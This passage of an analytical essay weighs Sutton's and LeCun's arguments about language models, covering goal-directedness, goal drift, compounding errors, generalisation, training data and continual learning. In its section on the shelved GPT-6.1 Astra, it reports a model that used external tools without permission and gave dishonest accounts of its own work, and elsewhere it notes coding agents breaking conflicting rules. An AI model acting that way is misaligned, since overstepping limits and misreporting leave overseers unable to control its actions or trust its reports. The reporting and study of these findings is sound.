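| An objective fixed in training | Lower the loss on the next token | Only while training lasts | Only while training lasts |
| A goal supplied in a prompt | Keep a fund's carbon emissions low | As text to continue | Yes, with varying reliability |
| A goal instilled by reward | A tendency to keep working until the tests pass | No | Probably, to some degree |
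| A dynamic goal | Dropping a research question for a better one | No | In part: it revises plans and subgoals |

The training objective is part of the engineers' program more than part of the network. It determines how the weights change, but the finished network need not represent the loss or tend to reduce it. When prompted, a base model may competently continue a story about someone who wants something, but nothing in its training favoured continuations in which that person succeeds.

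Sutton's argument is therefore convincing about base models, but much less so about agents trained by reinforcement learning. During their training, some actions were right by his own definition and became more likely for that reason. Sutton came close to admitting this when he made an exception for mathematics. He accepted that a system solving Olympiad problems can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal", but he would not extend the point to the empirical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

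If, as this concession grants, a model with a proof to find has a goal, then pretraining on human text doesn't prevent a system from having goals, and the remaining question is where else engineers can supply rewards. Software is an intermediate case, since running a program gives the agent information it might not have been able to work out. A reward for keeping a client happy is harder to write, and the result may take months to arrive. Sutton's answer to slow results is that an agent can learn a value function, which predicts the long-term outcome, and treat any rise in the prediction as an immediate reward. A chess player who takes a piece expects a better chance of winning, and a founder can likewise tell that they are getting closer to selling their company.

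Sutton can't easily object that a goal given by an engineer or a user isn't really the system's own. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and could be winning for a chess program or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. The squirrel did not choose to want nuts. McCarthy's definition also doesn't specify whose goals they must be, so a capable servant who spends the day on an employer's errands counts as intelligent.

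After the interview, Sutton repeated the objection in a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, which 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Sutton said that language models are very limited because they have no goals. According to the report, he meant models that rely mainly on human data, and he gave AlphaProof as an example of the alternative. He also quoted the psychologist William James, who took the mark of mind to be reaching a fixed end by varying means, a test that people can apply to behaviour.

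### Measuring the pursuit of a given goal

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as follows:

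GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

The researchers first tested each subtask separately to find out what a model's abilities would allow. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure every block several times. The researchers recorded each model's errors when its only task was to estimate a height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. Eight models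 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did this task and three others with three, four and five blocks, with 30 runs of each.

Most models fell short of what they could have done. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the ranking of the models was similar across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

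These results don't fit the view that a language model with a goal in its prompt is still "just a behaving system", since the better models used most of their ability to pursue the goal they were given. They fell short most clearly in gathering information, where Sutton would expect them to do badly. But Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to give quick, short answers could lead it to stop measuring early. Their experiment also tested only goals given in the prompt, and the models are much weaker than current ones.

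Behaviour alone can't show whether a system represents its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials, although fetching the key was a detour that made sense only as a means of reaching the goal. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal and several of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with that information.

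But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Keys in stories and games are usually worth having, so this may be a habit from pretraining that competes with the goal in the prompt, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

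### Whether the goal lasts

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, they told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received news stories and emails that encouraged the other aim but didn't instruct it to change. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its original goal, compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% counted as 0.2.

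When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily, to help it cut emissions later, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought more of the wrong stocks than in its undisturbed runs, in 240 attempts lasting up to 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. But it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already had.

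Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted little, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so this is only suggestive, but it fits what one would expect from a system that began as a text predictor. When the preceding text makes a continuation likely that conflicts with the instructions, the model has to go against that pattern to keep its goal.

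Newer models did better on the same test, but some still showed signs of goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that practically no model except GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure over 30 steps. They then let each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in the system prompt.

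In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt itself from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning went on pursuing profit, but Claude usually switched when it could reason first. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had missed the change or deliberately kept the old goal. This is a general difficulty with such tests, because a model behaves the same way in either case.

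Current agents work for far longer. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had them build browser games from a written specification, in runs that took hours and averaged about 1,000 calls to the model. The software compressed each agent's record of its work several times during a run. The researchers sampled operations from every quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each still served the task. Over full runs, the share that did was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's share was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last.

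Towards the end of large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that matched its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4%. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the game, usually through additions approved after the plan was written. This meets James's criterion of a fixed end pursued by varying means. It doesn't show that the agents achieved their ends, as the best configuration scored only 64.7 out of 100 for working game functions.

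It is debatable how much of this persistence comes from the model. Agent systems commonly include planning steps and checks that the work is finished, yet *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes drift as hard to catch, because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. In a small experiment, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) removed the external store in which an agent kept its commitments and changed nothing else. The agent then abandoned its own plan at practically every step. It completed none of its tasks even with the store, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents, but it shows that a goal can be stored in the surrounding software instead of the network. People also use written lists to keep track of their goals, and it is not obvious that where a goal is stored matters if the whole system keeps to it.

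### What models do when they can choose

In all these experiments, someone else set the model's goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing dynamic goals by letting models choose their own. In each of 144 rounds of a game, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times and compared them with 175 people, who received no payment or credit for learning the recipes.

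The people explored during the game, and though they brewed their chosen potion only 40% of the time, they got 64% right in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but then did worse in the test, because they had kept repeating a recipe that worked. Most models also preferred the easier potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It scored nearly perfectly in the test, and it repeated goals and chose easy ones about as often as people did. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced GPT-5's and Qwen's drop in the test but did not make their choices of goal much more human.

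Repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to brew potions, but the people had apparently also set themselves the aim of understanding the game. This resembles the intrinsic motivation Sutton would give an agent by adding a reward for improving its knowledge of its environment. Most of the models lacked this aim, or at least didn't act on it, but Gemini's results make it hard to argue that generative pretraining rules out such an aim. Choosing from six options is also far from forming a goal, and ARC-AGI-3 is a different and harder test in which players must infer the goal.

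### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Some recent evidence suggests that trained agents can be too persistent in pursuing a task. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

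Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Other accounts, including CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), relay the Journal's report, so they add little independent evidence.

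The behaviour that Jain described tends towards getting the task done, which poor instruction-following alone should not produce. A model that simply followed instructions badly should stop too early or do something irrelevant about as often as it overstepped. Reinforcement learning could easily produce this tendency, because a verifier that checks only the final result rewards an unauthorised route as much as an authorised one. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version in their game-building agents, whose few real violations mostly concerned how they had been told to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan.

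The most likely explanation is that the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt, that training made it pursue that goal strongly, and that it gave too little weight to the limits placed on it. The dishonest reports are harder to interpret. A model might misreport its actions to gain approval, or because it is imitating how such reports usually read. It would help to know whether the model finds another route when its usual one is blocked, and whether a clearer instruction about permission stops it from overstepping.

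*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) offers some support for the view that training instils preferences of this kind. It gave coding agents a series of programming tasks and a rule that favoured one of two conflicting values, such as efficiency or security. How readily the agents broke the rule depended on which value it favoured, which simple forgetfulness would not explain. Nothing in these cases suggests that an agent had formed an aim unconnected with its task or training, but "no goals" is a poor description of a system that its makers withheld partly because it would not stop to ask.

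## Arguments that prediction by gradient descent must be brittle

An agent can keep to its goal for hours and still ruin the work with one bad step. Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, uses a formula to argue that language models are bound to do this. LeCun, Sutton and others have also given more general reasons to expect systems that learn by prediction to fail on long or unfamiliar problems. These are mostly claims about performance, so they are easier to test than claims about what intelligence is.

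### Compounding errors

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible answers as paths through a branching tree of tokens, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the model out of the smaller tree. If e is the same for every token, errors are independent and the model can never get back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

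P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The success rate after n steps, (1 − e)^n, approaches zero as n grows, however small the per-step error rate e is. It falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. LeCun wrote in his slides that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign". He was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

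Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions all three assumptions. Critics have often focused on the assumption that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself has called this a strong assumption. But the argument can be made without it. Let eₖ be the probability that step k goes wrong when every earlier step was right. Then the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. If eₖ never falls below some fixed positive level, this product still shrinks towards zero as n grows.

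The more important assumption is that the model can never repair an error. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then corrects it to 102. If answers with corrected errors count as correct, the model never left the smaller tree. The term e is then the chance of an error that the model will never repair, which may be much lower than the chance of any error.

The effect of repair on long tasks depends on whether every error can still be repaired later. If a system catches half of its errors immediately and never notices the others, its per-step error rate e is halved. A model with 99% accuracy per step then has an even chance of completing 138 steps instead of 69, but its success rate still falls exponentially with the length of the task. If every error instead has a 50% chance of repair at each later step, the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r), where r is the chance of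 repair. With e at 1%, this is 0.5/0.51, or 98%, however long the task is.

| Steps | No repair | Half of errors caught at once, the rest permanent | Every error has a 50% chance of repair at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 71% | 98% |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 3% | 98% |

Which column applies depends on the task. An agent can revise a draft proof repeatedly, but it can't take back a payment. It also has to notice its errors, which is much easier with a verifier such as a proof checker. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, and proposes fitting both kinds of curve to real results. A model may also notice errors unaided. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer,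 revise it and finish with the right one, so errors don't necessarily accumulate.

### Long tasks in practice

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If accuracy per step is p, the longest task a model can complete with probability s has about ln s / ln p steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

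The researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

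To find out why the error rate rose as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long records, but wrong totals still made them less accurate. Because a network trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake, LeCun's formula is too optimistic for such models. The simulated fund managers seemed to continue their own earlier trades in much the same way.

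Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which their written reasoning never mentioned. Deleting the history also helped models without such training, so the second explanation may be enough. Under either explanation, the sensitivity to earlier errors came from pretraining, and later additions removed it.

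The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could do no more than six. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Those models are no longer the strongest, and adding numbers is much easier than most work, but the result shows that e can fall this low without the redesign that LeCun considered necessary.

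For realistic tasks, the best-known data come from the evaluation group METR, which compares agents' success rates on software tasks with the time people need for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fits these data well. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, and an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord thought this suggested that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is close to LeCun's account.

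The fit is imperfect, however. With a constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, found that it was four to six times shorter. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

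P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%, but lowers it on six-minute tasks from 93% to 84%.

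Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't show that agents get more reliable as they work, perhaps by recovering from mistakes. Suppose the tasks of any given length include easy and hard ones, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each. Nearly all the successes on long tasks are then on easy ones, so the average curve flattens just as it would if the failure rate fell during each task. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The simple formula is therefore wrong to assume that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one.

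LeCun's formula is thus a reasonable rough description of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but a poor argument that the method has a fixed limit. METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every seven months, whether the required success rate was 50% or 80%. In its comparison of failed runs, a later model was much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. The later model still struggled where there was no clear feedback, which fits the table above, since a system can't fix an error it can't detect.

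The formula also applies beyond gradient descent and language models, for example to a person who works through a long calculation and never checks it. It is an objection to producing an answer step by step without any correction, and current agents do not usually work that way.

### Whether training prefers solutions that generalise

Sutton's complaint is more fundamental because it concerns what the network learns. He told Patel that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," because it only finds a solution to the problems in the training data. If just one solution exists, the network finds it, but Sutton would not call this generalisation. When there are many, only some also work on new problems, and he says nothing in the algorithm favours those. In his view, a network that does generalise well does so because researchers kept adjusting the design until it did. He cited the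 damage that new training does to old knowledge as evidence of how badly networks generalise.

Patel replied that language models have progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what such models have already seen, and that those problems may have had only one right solution. This makes his claim hard to refute, since he can explain any success by saying no other solution was possible. Patel's better example was programming, where many different programs meet the same specification. He said coding agents were increasingly choosing designs that developers like. Sutton could have attributed this to the people who selected the training examples and rewards, but he repeated that nothing in the models would make them generalise well.

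Gradient descent favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so the claim that it has no preference among solutions is false if taken literally. Consider a model with two weights that multiplies them by the inputs 1 and 2 and adds the results, and suppose the correct output is 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5) all fit perfectly, as do infinitely many others. If training starts with both weights at zero, each step changes the second weight by twice as much as the first, because the slope is proportional to the inputs. Training therefore ends at (1, 2), the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the training objective doesn't include a preference for small weights.

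Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large networks are biased toward simple solutions. He illustrates this with a polynomial that has many terms and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty, so the model's ability to fit more complicated data does no harm. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it favors some solutions without ruling any out.

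Networks behave similarly. A well-known experiment from 2016 showed that an image classifier can learn random labels perfectly, which means that solutions that merely memorise the examples exist and training can find them. Given the true labels, the same kind of network generalises well. Wilson explains this with a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

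where N is the number of independent examples and P(h) is the weight that we gave solution h before seeing the data. If we give more weight to solutions with shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the solution. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, a solution that compresses to 10,000 bits can have a true error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits the margin is about 19 points, and at 10 million bits the formula guarantees nothing. What counts is the compressed size, not the number of weights. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, often compress to a smaller total size than smaller networks do.

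But Wilson partly agrees with Sutton about the source of the preference. Training usually estimates the slope from small random batches of examples, and many researchers have credited that randomness with good generalisation. Wilson cites one experiment in which gradient descent on the whole data set worked nearly as well. In another, researchers drew weights at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ordinarily trained ones. His explanation is that in a large network the simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than the bad ones, so almost any search finds them. On this account, the preference comes mostly from the network's design, which people chose.

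The evidence from transformers doesn't fully support Sutton's view that researchers put in the generalisation by hand. For image recognition, researchers once built in the rule that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Transformers don't have this rule built in, but Wilson cites a finding that trained transformers can follow it more closely than networks designed to obey it. The same general design also works for language and many other kinds of data. Researchers did choose that design because it worked, but they didn't tailor it to each problem.

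The stronger reason to take Sutton seriously is that he is concerned with situations the training data didn't cover, while the formula above covers only new examples from the same source as that data. Simplicity is less reliable in those situations, because the simplest rule that fits the examples may be a shortcut. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, looking for green is simpler than recognising a cow, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. Similarly, Reizinger and colleagues found that their three models, though equally good on familiar strings, behaved differently on unfamiliar ones.

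*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and networks, agrees that people generalise more robustly. It notes, among other evidence, that tiny, deliberate changes to an input still fool networks more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem. But it proposes to fix this by using gradient descent differently, with much larger networks, much larger steps and a small, varied data set. The proposal is speculative, but if it worked, it would show that Sutton is right that current models are brittle but that gradient descent itself is not the cause.

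### How much a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world, based on a comparison of a language model's training data with what a child sees. His figures have changed a good deal. The older ones below come from the Harvard lecture, and the newer ones come from an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 30 November 2026.

| Version | Text | A child's vision by age four | Child's data compared with the model's |
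|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours = 1,150 terabytes | About 58 times as much (LeCun says 50) |
| November 2026 | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second × 16,000 waking hours = 115 terabytes | 1.3–1.9 times as much |

The arithmetic is right in both versions. (雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report of his September 2026 talk, gives the child 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours, so this is presumably a slip.) LeCun now claims that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest language models, rather than far more. The claim changed partly because models now train on more text, but mainly because he reduced his estimate for each nerve fibre from ten bytes a second to one.

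To show that text is inadequate, LeCun needs the premise that vision supplies something important that writing leaves out. He says text captures only a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge and gives a model little intuitive understanding of physics, causes and space. This is plausible, but comparing the number of bytes in visual and written data does not support it, even if the quantities are equal.

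Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw rate of sensory data meaningless, because most of what we see is predictable from what we saw a moment ago. It estimates that an image contains the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Even if every waking second brought a completely new picture worth 1,000 tokens, a four-year-old would have received about 58 billion tokens, roughly 1/350 of the 20 trillion in LeCun's estimate for text. LeCun could reply that redundancy is useful, since a learner can find structure only where one part of the data helps predict another, but then the number of bytes wouldn't be what matters.

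The same essay points out that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. A child blind from birth misses practically all the data in LeCun's calculation, so if that child develops normal intelligence, those data can't be necessary for it. This reply counters only the claim about the optic nerve. A blind child still touches, moves and hears, so the reply doesn't rule out Sutton's view that learning requires acting on the world and observing the results.

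LeCun's favourite example of human learning also fits badly with an argument about the quantity of data. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, he says, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. A 17-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours. If billions of hours of video are not enough, the problem must be how the system learns from visual data rather than how much it has.

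### Predicting every pixel

LeCun attributes that fault to having to predict every detail, including details that can't be inferred from the model's input. In the September talk he gave the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in and whether the light changes, which a generative model can't determine from the current frame. He therefore calls predicting pixels a false problem, and thinks a system should learn to predict an abstract description of what comes next that leaves out whatever is unpredictable.

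A language model can give a probability to each possible next token because its vocabulary is limited. It couldn't do this for every possible picture, since even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A model that instead outputs a single picture and minimises its average squared error will blend the possible futures. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error shows two faint balls, one on each side.

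However, learning is still possible when the data contains unpredictable detail. Pure noise adds only to the irreducible part of the loss, which doesn't depend on the weights, so on average it doesn't push them in any direction. It does make each training step less reliable, and a network of limited size may reduce its loss more by modelling the texture of leaves than by learning that a dropped cup will fall. How serious these problems are depends on the size of the network and the amount of data.

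Generative models can also avoid having to list every possible picture, for example by turning an image into a sequence of tokens and predicting them one at a time. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that fairly small models learned to generate images this way, and that in many text-to-image systems the part that reads the text is larger than the part that makes the image. LeCun's slide headed "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images" is therefore wrong if it means that they can't produce good images. His more careful claim is that producing images is a poor way to learn how the world works, but the companies building video generators are betting that a model trained to make each frame realistic will learn the physics.

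The pixel argument doesn't apply to language models trained only on text, and LeCun accepts that generative prediction works for them. His case against generative models in general therefore requires both that text doesn't contain enough information about the world and that generative training can't make good use of video, which does. Neither claim is an objection to gradient descent, which he would use to train his own alternative.

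### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that no feasible amount of computation can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They conclude that such a system is "astronomically unlikely" in the next few decades, and that whatever companies build in the meantime will be a decoy.

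They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

- She can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, with no errors or bias in the data.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do exists.
- Her program only has to do slightly better than chance, and her method only has to find such a program with some small probability.

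The formal problem gives her a size limit K and asks for a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n symbols to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If B contains 100 behaviours and Bₛ contains five, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

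The proof works by showing that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, one receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must decide whether some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, one could run it on the samples and tell which case holds by checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since the known problem is intractable, her fast method can't exist.

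*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the weak point in this step. Dr. Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour, but the samples in the known problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable, such as a cryptographic scrambling function. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on scrambled data, in which case it wouldn't solve the known problem and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if her method has to work for every source, and it then shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

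Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can carry out encryption and other algorithms by hand. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the problem may become easier if the data include their intermediate steps. The data might also include working code for the algorithm. A successful repair would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, prove that it is hard to learn in some respect that matters, and account for learners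 whose built-in biases happen to suit it.

That last requirement connects the theorem to the dispute between Sutton and Wilson. No learner does well on every conceivable problem, so success depends on whether its biases match the problems it faces. Wilson argues that large networks are biased toward simple solutions and that real-world problems tend to have them. The theorem doesn't address this argument, because it concerns the worst possible source of data.

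Current language models predict human writing far better than chance, but good results at one level of complexity can't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues say that this performance won't scale up. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, regardless of how well any model performs, but Guerzhoy is explicit that learning human behaviour could still turn out to be intractable. Even then, the result would apply only to behaving as people do. Under a definition based on what a system can do, a system could still be generally intelligent if it proved theorems or designed drugs in ways no person would.

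## The argument that learning stops when training stops

A company may run a language model for months after training ends, and the model's weights stay the same throughout. Users correct its mistakes and its facts go out of date, but every conversation starts from the same network. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said it was strange to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns. In his view all learning is continual, and the field needs the phrase "continual learning" only because it has come to think of learning as a separate phase.

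### Why companies freeze the weights

The main reason is technical. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Sutton co-wrote, explains that simply continuing to train a network on new data usually changes it too much or too little. Engineers who want to add a lot of new material therefore tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

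Freezing the weights also protects a model from its users. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily persuade a model to be racist. Sutton acknowledged that freezing also preserves the knowledge that people work hard to make correct during post-training.

Some products do update their weights. The programming tool Cursor, for example, trains its Tab autocomplete model in large batches on data from the feature's many users. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, accepts that this is continual learning, but he wants to be able to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users. By Javed's account, however, updating the whole model on one example at a time, instead of in large batches, destroys much of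 what it had learned.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed think that no amount of training before release could make later learning unnecessary. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javed presented this as the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act even with unlimited data.

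In Sutton's version, an agent can't exactly model a world full of other minds like its own, so it has to rely on approximations. The best approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning as it moves.

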